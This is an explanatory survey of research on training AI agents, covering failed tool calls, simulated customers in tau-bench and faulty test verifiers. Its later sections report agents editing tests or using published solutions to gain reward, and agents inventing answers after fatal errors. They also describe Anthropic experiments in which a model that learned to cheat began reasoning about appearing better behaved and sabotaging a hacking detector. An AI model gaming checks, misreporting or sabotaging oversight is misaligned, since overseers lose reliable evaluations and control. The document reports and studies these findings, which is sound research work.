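
Some failures were plainly the agent's fault. In one task, a user asked for a bank balance and supplied the required access token. When the call timed out, a small model trained by reinforcement learning asked for the token again, though it could have repeated the call.

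The two largest losses are harder to interpret because only an immediate retry earned credit, so the test may have penalised reasonable behaviour. If a service rejects an agent's credentials, sending the same ones again is unlikely to help, and a sensible agent might tell the user. If a service has received too many requests, the agent should usually wait, but the test gave it no way to do so. Excluding these two errors, the average loss is 21 points instead of 29.

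Retrying after a timeout can also be dangerous. Suppose the support agent asks the payment service to refund £34 and gets no reply. The service may already have sent the money, so a second request could pay the customer twice. A careful agent would first check whether the refund went through, but the test gives no credit for this check. An agent that learned to maximise its score on such a test could therefore become less safe.

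Real faults can also last longer than one call. When Zhou and colleagues let the timeout recur on up to three calls, the success rate of the small model from the bank example fell from 47.7 to 14.6 per cent.

The researchers introduced one of these errors into every attempt, so the effect on a working system depends on how often such errors occur in use. If one call in 100 returned a "too many requests" error, a loss of 43 points per error would lower the average success rate of single-call tasks by about 0.4 points. But a task with 20 calls would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one error, assuming the errors were independent.

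### Larger models are not reliably more robust

Three families of models in the study came in several sizes, all based on Alibaba's Qwen3. MUA-RL and LoopTool had been further trained to use tools through reinforcement learning. The losses below are in percentage points, listed from the smallest model to the largest.

| Family and sizes | Extra tools | Misleading descriptions | Failed calls |
|---|---|---|---|
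| Qwen3: 8B, 14B, 32B | 17, 14, 10 | 41, 46, 37 | 29, 25, 38 |
| MUA-RL: 8B, 14B, 32B | 16, 9, −1 | 40, 33, 40 | 23, 20, 22 |
| LoopTool: 8B, 32B | 17, 12 | 43, 51 | 30, 40 |

Larger models were better at ignoring extra tools, but they weren't consistently better at handling misleading descriptions or failed calls. LoopTool's accuracy after a failed call fell from 41.8 to 38.3 per cent as the model grew, so the pattern can't be explained entirely by stronger models having more points to lose. Developers can't assume that a larger model of the same kind will fix these problems, at least up to 32 billion parameters.

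### Did training make the agents fragile?

A loss in these tests does not show that synthetic training caused it, because a model without that training may have the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues tested several models both with and without extra training in tool use, so the two can be compared. The models in the table below were trained with the ToolRL method, or an imitation-based version of it, on synthetic tool calls without runtime errors.

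| Model | Extra training | Original tasks (%) | After a failed call (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 57.3 | 36.8 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 70.4 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 51.8 | 34.3 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 62.8 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 60.8 | 37.1 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 63.8 | 32.3 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 59.8 | 2.1 |

Reinforcement learning raised the scores of all three models on the original tasks by 3 to 13 points, but left them slightly worse after a failed call. These decreases are small and may be due to chance, but the gains clearly did not carry over to tasks in which something went wrong. Supervised fine-tuning did much more harm, and the model trained this way almost never recovered from an error.

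MUA-RL uses a different reinforcement learning method and richer interaction, training agents in conversations with simulated users. After failed tool calls, its 8B and 32B versions scored 7 and 9 points above the corresponding Qwen3 models, but its 14B version scored 7 points below.

### One model, two kinds of training

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) compares the two kinds of training more directly. The researchers built an artificial map service from public data about places in Beijing and gave it 12 tools for finding details such as phone numbers, coordinates, distances and ticket prices. They replaced the places' names and phone numbers with random ones so that the model could not answer from memory. Tasks required up to six steps. For example, the agent might have to look up coordinates before it could calculate a distance.

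The team trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 tasks, one by supervised fine-tuning and one by reinforcement learning, until both had mastered the original service. The 880 test tasks used different places from the training tasks. The team then altered the service in several ways to find out which parts of the agents' skill remained.

Neither model had much trouble with superficial changes of format, such as a result in a table instead of the usual structured data. Both were less accurate when the team reworded requests or surrounded them with irrelevant detail. The two models differed most when the tools changed.

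### Familiar names and unread instructions

The researchers changed tool names or descriptions in three main ways. They made small edits to names or used synonyms, so that `search_map_coordinates` became `lookup_location_latlong`. They replaced names with meaningless labels such as `Tool_a2fb`, so that only the description showed what the tool did. They kept some familiar names but changed the descriptions to forbid the tools' former use, and provided another tool for that purpose.

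When tool names became meaningless or misleading, the imitation-trained model made many more invalid calls and its accuracy fell sharply. It often called tools by the names it had learned, even when the descriptions ruled this out. Familiar names sometimes misled the reinforcement-trained model too, but it made fewer errors and lost less accuracy. The researchers conclude that imitation taught the model to associate a situation with a name, while reinforcement learning made it rely more on what the tool does.

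A changed pricing rule caused a similar failure. In training, an adult ticket cost half the listed price, but in one test the description changed this to a tenth. In one example, the imitation-trained model noted the new rate but calculated the price with the old one.

Longer training made the agents less robust to many of these changes, even as their scores on the unchanged service rose. Robustness declined more steeply in the imitation-trained model. Developers often save several versions of a model during training and choose the one with the best score. If that score comes only from the original synthetic environment, they may choose one of the most fragile versions.

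### Feedback that changes the plan

In another test, a tool returned a message saying that it was obsolete and naming a replacement. The reinforcement-trained model usually switched to the new tool or found another way to continue. The imitation-trained model tended to treat the message as a successful result, make up the missing information and continue with its original plan.

The researchers scored how quickly an agent adapted as e^−(n−1), where n is the number of invalid attempts. An agent that changes course after one failed attempt scores 1, and one that does so after two scores 0.37. When the reply pointed to a new tool or a corrected value, the reinforcement-trained model scored above 0.86, while the imitation-trained model's score fell to almost zero.

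Both models had trouble with less explicit signals. If a tool returned an empty result with no explanation, neither model reliably looked for another source, and both became worse at doing so as training continued. A shop's order system might, for example, return a blank page during an outage. The support agent would then have to work out that a missing record does not prove that the customer never bought the kettle.

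The comparison does not isolate the learning method. During reinforcement learning, the agent received basic error codes when its calls failed, whereas the imitation-trained model saw only successful examples. The imitation-trained model's weakness may therefore come from what its examples left out. Adding disturbed examples to the fine-tuning data made the model more robust, which gives this explanation some support. Imitation learning theory also predicts this weakness.

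### Steps in the wrong order

Reinforcement learning gave much less protection when the researchers reversed the dependencies between tools. If tool B had needed tool A's output in training, A now needed B's output. The tool descriptions stated the new order, but both models' accuracy dropped steeply, and they often acted as if the old order still applied.

For the refund agent, an equivalent change would be a new rule that it must open a support case before it can see an order. An agent that had always started with the order might keep trying to open the order first, even after reading the new instructions.

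The reinforcement-trained model could adapt its plan in a simpler case. When the team offered one tool that did the work of two, the model generally used it. This suggests it had learned to replace or skip a familiar step but still depended on the general order of its training tasks.

The researchers also converted the map service into a medical registration system and tested the models without retraining. The reinforcement-trained model kept 96.15 per cent of its original accuracy, and the imitation-trained model 71.96 per cent. But each medical tool corresponded to one map tool, with the same dependencies, so the result shows that the reinforcement-trained model could apply a known procedure to new subject matter. A real hospital would probably also require a new procedure, which is closer to the test that both models failed.

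### Answers invented after a fatal error

The researchers made some test tasks impossible by removing a necessary fact from the request or having an irreplaceable tool return a fatal error. The correct response was to explain that the task could not be completed, but both models rarely did so.

After a fatal error, the imitation-trained model gave an answer without mentioning the problem. The reinforcement-trained model sometimes refused to answer, but when it did not refuse, it often said that the tool was unavailable and then invented an answer. This is less misleading for a user who reads the whole response, but a program that uses only the final answer would receive an invented one in both cases.

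The researchers link the behaviour to the reward, which was

0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × format

Every training task had a solution, so a refusal never matched the stored answer and earned nothing for accuracy, while a guess with probability p of being right earned 0.8p on average. Even a very unlikely guess was at least as good as a refusal, so training gave the agent no reason to refuse.

This explanation is plausible for the reinforcement-trained model, but it can't account for the imitation-trained model, which received no reward and refused even less often. Both models were trained on tasks that always had an answer. The researchers restored much of the ability to refuse by adding examples of fatal errors and refusals to the imitation data. They did not report testing reinforcement learning with a reward for correct refusals, so the role of the reward remains a hypothesis.

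### A check with a live map service

To test whether these failures were specific to the artificial service, the team replaced its distance tool with a live one from Amap, a Chinese map provider. They retrained both models with data from the live tool and repeated many of the tests. The main patterns reappeared, including the imitation-trained model's trouble with new tool names and both models' tendency not to refuse.

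The check shows that the failures don't depend on invented distances. But only one of the 12 tools was live, and the researchers still introduced the disturbances themselves. The models had also trained on data from the live tool, so the check doesn't measure what happens when an agent moves from a simulated tool to a real one.

### Would newer models do better?

Most models in these studies are small, and all are old or weak by the standards of late 2026. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* relies on one model from 2024, and o4-mini, the only commercial model in AgentRobustBench, dates from 2025. Zhou and colleagues have opened a public leaderboard that accepts results from others, but the entries they reproduce are all their own.

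Their data give some reason to expect that models will get better at handling misleading descriptions. Excluding the two alterations with questionable scoring, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B lost the least, at 13 and 19 points, compared with an average of 31. Both models reason at length before they answer, which may help them compare tools' descriptions instead of choosing by name. The researchers had switched this reasoning off in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, so the results may understate what those models can do.

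The evidence is less encouraging for failed calls. o4-mini lost an average of 28 points on these, close to the overall mean, though it may sometimes have had good reason not to retry. The multilingual results also show that GPT-5, a much stronger model, can understand a request and still give the tool an invalid value.

Because the tasks are short, it is also uncertain how well the results apply to longer ones. In a longer task, the agent has more opportunities to notice a mistake, try another tool or ask the user a question. But it will also meet more errors, and it can base every later step on a result it invented.

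## What changes when simulated users are replaced by people?

Agents tend to score lower when people replace simulated users. In a test with 451 people, an agent completed 63.6 per cent of its customer-service tasks, compared with up to 77.8 per cent when language models played the customers. The simulated customers were also more polite and gave more of their details at the start. Very few experiments show how training with simulated users affects an agent. In the most careful one, training with the usual kind of simulated user did not measurably improve the agent's performance with people.

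### How τ-bench plays the customer

τ-bench, a benchmark from the customer-service AI company Sierra, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each task has an instruction that describes a customer and is hidden from the agent. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, give the example of Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. The test has four steps:

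1. A language model (originally GPT-4) reads the instruction and writes to the agent as Mei Davis.
2. The agent replies, or calls tools that read and change the shop's database. The simulated customer sees the replies but not the tool calls.
3. The conversation continues until the simulated customer writes a marker that ends it.
4. A program compares the final database with the expected one, and searches the agent's messages for any information the customer needed.

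The reward is r_action × r_output, where each factor is 1 if its check succeeds and 0 otherwise. For Mei Davis, the return of the bottle must be the only change to the database, and the agent must mention both 54.04 and 41.64.

This check works only if each instruction has exactly one correct outcome, so the team rewrote instructions until they found no ambiguity. Real customers' requests do not go through this process. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent can earn the reward while breaking the rules, for example by returning the bottle without asking for confirmation.

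The simulated customers make mistakes too. For *τ²-Bench* (2025), which describes the benchmark's successor, annotators checked conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent. The simulated customer's error rate was 40 per cent in retail tasks and 47 per cent in airline tasks, including critical errors that made success impossible, at rates of 12 and 13 per cent respectively. The overall error rate was 16 per cent in telecoms, where the software tightly limits what the customer can do.

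### 451 people in the simulator's place

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States to play τ-bench's customers. Each participant read an instruction and talked to an agent built on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

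They compared the behaviour of models and people on four scores:

- **Communication style** covers the length, politeness and punctuation of messages.
- **Information pattern** covers how much the customer discloses, and how early.
- **Clarification** covers expressions of doubt or certainty, questions, and challenges to the agent.
- **Error reaction** covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

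Each score averages several measures, such as the percentage of messages that contain a polite phrase. If a measure is M for the model and H for people, their similarity is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 per cent of its messages and people in 15.3 per cent, which gives a similarity of about 48.

A fifth component, the calibration error, compares the agent's success rates with the model and with people. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, took the absolute difference between the two rates at each level, and averaged these differences, weighting each level by its number of tasks. The sixth component compares the ratings that models and people gave the agent afterwards. The User-Sim Index is the average of all six, with the calibration error converted to 100 × (1 − error).

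| Who played the customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
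| UserLM-8B, fine-tuned to imitate users | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 0.101 | 61.7 |

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically; Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost ten points below the much older GPT-4o.

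The index gives all six components equal weight, although an agent is more likely to fail because of a missing order number than because of a customer's punctuation. GPT-5.1 has a higher index than GPT-4o, but its calibration error is nearly twice as large. A developer who mainly wants to predict how often an agent will succeed should therefore look at the calibration error instead of the index.

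### How the simulated customers behave

In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the human participant typed only a name and a postcode. GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, gave those details in full sentences and explained that it did not remember the order number. It later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the person needed eight.

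People used three words or fewer in 29.0 per cent of their messages, compared with 1.0 per cent for GPT-4o when it simulated users. The simulated users also objected less to mistakes. When the agent opened the wrong airline booking, a participant repeated "Wrong reservation", whereas GPT-4o apologised and suggested another way forward. Zhou and colleagues measured such reactions by searching all messages for certain words, so their figures don't show whether the agent had made an error first.

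Asking a model to act more like a person did not solve the problem. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to people's 11 per cent. But the share of messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, about twice the human rate. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

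The problem also occurs outside customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large difference between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks.

### Higher scores and an unreliable reward

The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models as simulated customers than with people, by up to 14 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues argue that cooperative customers put the agent in an "easy mode". This is plausible, but they did not vary one behaviour at a time, so they can't tell which difference mattered. The agent succeeded less often with models fine-tuned to imitate people than with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following instructions. If so, these models were playing the customer role badly rather than realistically.

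The automatic reward had little relation to the participants' judgements. They considered the agent successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that earned no reward, and a failure or only a partial success in 33 per cent of those that earned one. They rated qualities such as efficiency and smoothness almost the same whether or not the conversation earned a reward.

The reward may still have been right, because a customer can't inspect the database and may leave satisfied although the agent has sent the refund to the wrong card. Some of the apparent failures may also have been correct refusals. The survey listed a refusal on policy grounds as a kind of "no", and 81 per cent of these refusals earned the reward. The reward and the survey measure different things, and training an agent only on the reward does not directly teach it to make the conversation pleasant.

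A language model's ratings would be a poor substitute for people's. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale, but judged task completion slightly more strictly.

### Differences between groups of people

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulated customers represent some people better than others. They selected 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six difficulty levels, which they defined by how often GPT-4o succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. Participants from four countries then attempted four tasks each, with GPT-4o as the agent. Most groups had about 40 people.

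| Participants | Agent's success rate (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1 | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4 | 20.5 |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
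| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

Because of how the researchers chose the tasks, the average success rate with simulated customers was 50 per cent. On average, the simulation was therefore about right for speakers of Standard American English, but it overestimated success by about 11 percentage points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference between the two groups remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Differences between countries were not significant. The Standard American English speakers were White and the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people.

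Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that simulated customers make the hardest tasks look harder than they are. The agent had failed these tasks in all five simulated attempts, but succeeded in 30.8 per cent of attempts with US participants. Part of this gap is probably a selection effect. An agent with a true success rate of 20 per cent on a task has a 33 per cent chance of failing five times in a row, and would probably do better in a retest even with the same simulator. Selection can't explain the difference between dialect groups, because both groups' tasks came from the same set.

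The choice of simulator alone can change an agent's score. Across all 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who updated the simulator between two tests could mistake the higher score for an improvement in the agent.

The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2 per cent of the failures with people and 40.0 per cent of those with simulators. This makes both studies harder to interpret, because participants playing customers may misread or forget part of their instructions, whereas real customers already know what they bought and what they want. Some of the drop in success may therefore come from role-playing. But real customers might be harder to serve than participants, since their own money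 is at stake.

### Does training with simulated users help with people?

These comparisons concern testing, but a simulated user can also distort training. If simulated customers always volunteer their details, an agent gains nothing by learning to ask for them.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how the choice of simulated user affects which assistant people prefer. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, by reinforcement learning and varied only the simulated user. One simulator was a larger Qwen model instructed to play a user. Another was the same larger model fine-tuned on messages people had written to chatbots. Two language models judged the conversations and set the reward. Afterwards, 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants at once and chose the better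 reply at each turn.

Training with the role-playing model raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But people preferred the trained assistant's replies to the untrained assistant's only 50.6 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1 per cent of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3 per cent of comparisons with the assistant trained with the role-playing model.

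This is strong evidence that an unrealistic simulated user can waste training, at least for small assistants that help with writing. The finding may apply less to agents that use tools. In automatic tests, the choice between these two simulators made no significant difference to performance in maths or coding, where an answer is usually right or wrong. A refund decision also has a right answer, but the agent must first get the necessary facts from the customer.

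The best simulator for training may also depend on the task. Suh and colleagues built their fine-tuned simulator in much the same way as UserLM-8B, which imitated τ-bench's customers poorly. Messages to a chatbot show well how people ask for help with writing, but a model doesn't learn from them how to follow a detailed customer profile.

Tests with people are rarer and smaller for agents that act. *CollabBench* (2026) reports that 15 people finished household tasks in fewer steps with an agent trained to collaborate than with the original model. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained agents with simulated users on several kinds of task, including some from τ-bench. They report that the trained agents could do better with real users than with simulated ones, and attribute this to the guidance people naturally offer. Real users are therefore not always harder to work with, but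 this result doesn't compare agents before and after training, so it doesn't show whether training helped them with real users.

None of these results shows whether a customer-service agent trained with simulated customers gets better at serving people. No published experiment appears to test this, and Suh and colleagues name τ-bench as a direction for future work.

Researchers more often test agents with a different simulator than with people. In *MIMESIS* (2026), four training methods raised a model's score on τ-bench tasks from 3.0 to between 12.7 and 19.4 with GPT-5.6 as the customer, and from 0.6 to between 18.2 and 26.1 with Claude Opus 5. The agents had therefore learned something that worked with more than one simulator, but both simulators may be unrealistic in the same ways.

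Making the simulated customers more difficult doesn't necessarily help either. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced random sentences in the customers' replies with a note saying the sentence was inaudible. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, an agent trained with complete replies scored 53.9 per cent when tested with complete replies, but 41.2 per cent when about 40 per cent of sentences were missing. An agent trained with that many gaps did no better in the second test, scoring 39.2 per cent. A modified training method improved results, mostly on another benchmark. All the customers were simulated, and real people don't leave out sentences at random.

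### What simulators are still good for

Simulated customers are cheap enough to use in large numbers and can repeat the same request as often as a developer likes. This makes it practical to measure pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. Developers can also test early versions of an agent without involving real customers. If a simulator inflates every agent's score by about the same amount, developers can still use it to identify the best agent.

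*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated with real conversations for four released versions of a support agent at the Brazilian digital bank Nubank. The versions' scores in simulation correlated highly with their scores in real conversations. Nubank then used more than 16,000 simulated conversations to choose a new language model for the agent's successor. In a live trial, the new model increased by 8.82 percentage points the share of cases that customers completed without asking for human support, with no significant change in satisfaction.

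Four versions are too few to establish that the simulator ranks agents reliably, because a random ordering would be correct one time in 24. The live trial shows that Nubank chose a good model, but not that it would have chosen a worse one without simulation. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator. Still, Nubank used simulation only to decide which versions to test live. *CARE* (2026), which describes another system for improving customer-service agents, uses simulation the same way because simulated results do not extend to real customers' satisfaction.

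The two τ-bench studies don't show whether simulators rank agents correctly, because people talked to only one agent in each study. In the writing experiment, the ranking was wrong. The role-playing simulator put the assistant trained with it 20 points above the untrained one, but people had no preference between them. Even the more realistic simulator gave that assistant a 12-point lead. The judges that produced these scores had also set the reward in training, so some of the error may come from them. A developer should be most suspicious of a ranking when one of the agents was trained with the simulator or judge that produced it.

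## What do agents learn from faulty tasks and rewards?

An agent trained by reinforcement learning can learn to cheat if its verifier accepts wrong solutions. Faulty verifiers are common. In two audits, a language model searching for wrong solutions that would pass found one for about a fifth of coding tasks. Anthropic found problems in over 10 per cent of the environments it was using to train its models. Experiments show that a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks can become more willing to deceive and sabotage elsewhere. Anthropic suspects that faulty environments contributed to incidents involving its models in 2026, but has not established this.

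### How an environment rewards the wrong behaviour

Suppose the shop that sold the cracked kettle trains a programming agent on a copy of its own code. The function that calculates refunds leaves out the delivery charge, so a customer who paid £34 for a kettle and £4 for delivery gets back only £34. The agent's task is to correct the function. The verifier runs a test that checks that the refund is £38, and the reward is 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails. But the agent can also edit the file that contains the test.

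In a group of eight attempts, the agent might correct the function twice, change the expected refund in the test to £34 twice, and fail four times. The corrections and the edits each earn 1 and the failures earn 0, so the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Group relative policy optimisation then gives each correction and each edit an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, so training makes both more likely. Over many rounds, training would probably favour the edits, because an attempt to correct a program often fails, while changing one number in a test rarely does.

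If the developers restore the original test before running it, the edits earn no reward and each correction gets an advantage of +1.73. But a test with only one order still can't distinguish a correct function from one that returns £38 for every order. Loose rewards caused trouble long before language-model agents existed. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent in a boat-racing game scored on average 20 per cent more than human players by circling a lagoon and hitting the same three targets without finishing the race.

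A task that nobody can solve honestly is worse. Suppose the test contains a typing error and expects £39, so every correct function fails. If the agent edits the test in one of its eight attempts, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven honest ones get −0.38. Training then encourages only cheating. Developers who discard tasks that are too hard might still keep this one, because they would expect a pass rate of one in eight from a difficult but useful task.

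A verifier can also check that the agent did what the user wanted without checking that it did nothing else. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, looked for this fault in two benchmarks that researchers also use for training. One AppWorld task asks the agent to send payment requests to colleagues who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The correct solution sends three requests, but the tests still passed when Abrich repeated the last one, because they matched requests to people without counting the requests. In 36 runs on WorkArena, which uses real business software, Abrich filled in a form field that the task had not mentioned. The verifier passed all 36 when it checked only after submission.

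Abrich planted these errors by hand, so the results don't show how often agents make them. In 29 failed runs from AppWorld's baseline tests, though, the agent made the same payment request twice. An agent that does this in the dinner task gets the same reward as one that doesn't, so training would neither encourage nor discourage it. Adding a count to the tests fixed the problem. Comparing the whole final database with the expected one, as τ-bench does, would also catch a second refund.

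### Tests that reject correct solutions

Some of the best evidence about faulty verifiers comes from benchmarks, because outsiders can inspect them. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on a real problem in an open-source Python project. The agent must fix the code without seeing the tests used to grade its work. To create this version of SWE-bench in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks. Developers widely used it to compare coding agents.

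OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent:

- In 35.5 per cent of the tasks, the tests demanded particular details of implementation. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.
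- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.
- The other 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose these tasks because they were hard, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty tasks are 16 per cent of the full 500, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), while a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. The best models had already scored 80.3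 per cent, so on that estimate at least ten of those percentage points must have come from broken tasks. Models could have passed these through loose tests, lucky guesses or memorised solutions.

These figures describe benchmarks, but the same faults can arise in training tasks, which developers also build from the history of public code. A training task that requires a function name it never mentions penalises sound work and rewards an agent for guessing or remembering what the test contains.

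### Tests that accept wrong solutions

Other researchers looked for tests that are too lenient. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each patch that passed beside the reference solution to check that the two behaved differently. This check was necessary because, when the model could not see the reference solution, 31 per cent of its supposed exploits turned out to be that solution.

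In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), researchers told three strong models to find shortcuts in command-line tasks, and another model judged whether they had cheated. *Veritas* (2026) reports several audits, including one that removed part of a reference solution to see whether the tests would then fail. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) examines artificial websites built for training to check whether an agent could complete the tasks at all.

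| Audit | Tasks | Fault | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajan | 49 from SWE-bench Verified | Accepts a patch that differs from the reference on some input | 22% (Claude Sonnet 4 as attacker), 58% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |
| | | Accepts a patch that differs on a case in the problem description | 8% (Claude Sonnet 4), 22% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |
| *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* | 1,860 from five command-line benchmarks | Accepts a shortcut from at least one model | 22% |
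| *Veritas* | 106 from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark | Gives full marks to an incomplete solution | 34% |
| | 82 from Agents' Last Exam | Accepts a wrong answer or rejects a correct one | 33% |
| *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* | Artificial websites, before repairs | Counts as solvable, but two further checks disagree | 12% |

The newer attacker found more than twice as many weaknesses in the same 49 tasks, so an environment that seems sound for one model may not be sound for its successor. Repairing the tests doesn't always solve the problem. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, but Rajan could still cheat in 23 of a sample of 100 afterwards. Some verifiers are much stronger. Rajan's attacker failed to cheat on any of the 61 tasks in a set of scientific problems.

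These models had been told to cheat, so the table shows what the verifiers would allow, which is more than an ordinary agent would exploit. Rajan therefore also examined successful trajectories that other researchers had used to train an open coding agent. Of the 873 trajectories whose patches differed from the reference solution, 6.9 per cent had wrong patches that passed the tests. One of these patches removed security checks from a login system. In a second training set the figure was 5.4 per cent. Language models made all these judgements, and no person checked them. A second model agreed with most of the first model's verdicts, but its own verdicts would have raised the 6.9 per cent figure.

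Both sets were for supervised fine-tuning, where developers use verifiers to decide which examples are good enough to copy, so faulty verifiers affect imitation as well as reinforcement learning. It is less certain whether a few wrong examples do much harm. Rajan makes no claim about this, but cites an experiment on short Python problems in which leaky tests changed the score on new problems by only 0.20 points. A few unrelated mistakes may have little effect, but training can repeatedly reinforce a trick that works on many tasks.

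### What Anthropic found in its own environments

Outsiders can rarely inspect the environments that large developers use in training, but Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes problems in the company's own. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the software that runs them, and asked their owners to test and repair them. It flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in the production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and put them back only after repairs.

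Anthropic does not break this figure down, so it is unclear how many of the environments rewarded cheating or how much of the training took place in them. The figure also leaves out any faults that the checks missed. In some cases, automated monitors had correctly flagged an environment, but human reviewers dismissed the warning as a false alarm.

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview after the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also begun adding excessive disclaimers, because they earned a reward intended to encourage honesty. OpenAI calls this kind of behaviour "reward-seeking", meaning that a model forms an idea of its grader and adapts to what it expects the grader to reward. Partly trained versions of several leading models have reasoned about their graders without special prompting.

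*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, also says that agents tended to hack rewards in early experiments. In coding tasks, they often obtained a published solution instead of writing their own. Such a solution would pass any test of the program, however thorough, so the developers had to restrict what the agents could access.

Anthropic also states that environments that allow cheating, or that cannot be solved without it, are "disproportionately large contributors to misaligned behavior". It calls this an empirical finding, but the post does not quantify their contribution or compare it with that of other causes. The supporting evidence comes mainly from experiments in which researchers taught models to cheat and then observed what else changed.

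### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known of these experiments, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a pre-trained model about ways to cheat, either through invented documents or in its instructions. They then used reinforcement learning on the model in coding environments from Anthropic's real training, choosing ones that could be cheated. As expected, the model learned to cheat.

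It also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious people and reasoned about harmful goals. When researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear better behaved than it was. When they asked it to work on a program that detects reward hacking, it tried to weaken the program in 12 per cent of attempts.

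MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied ordinary safety training, which used chat-style conversations. Afterwards the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested the model only by talking to it would have missed the problem.

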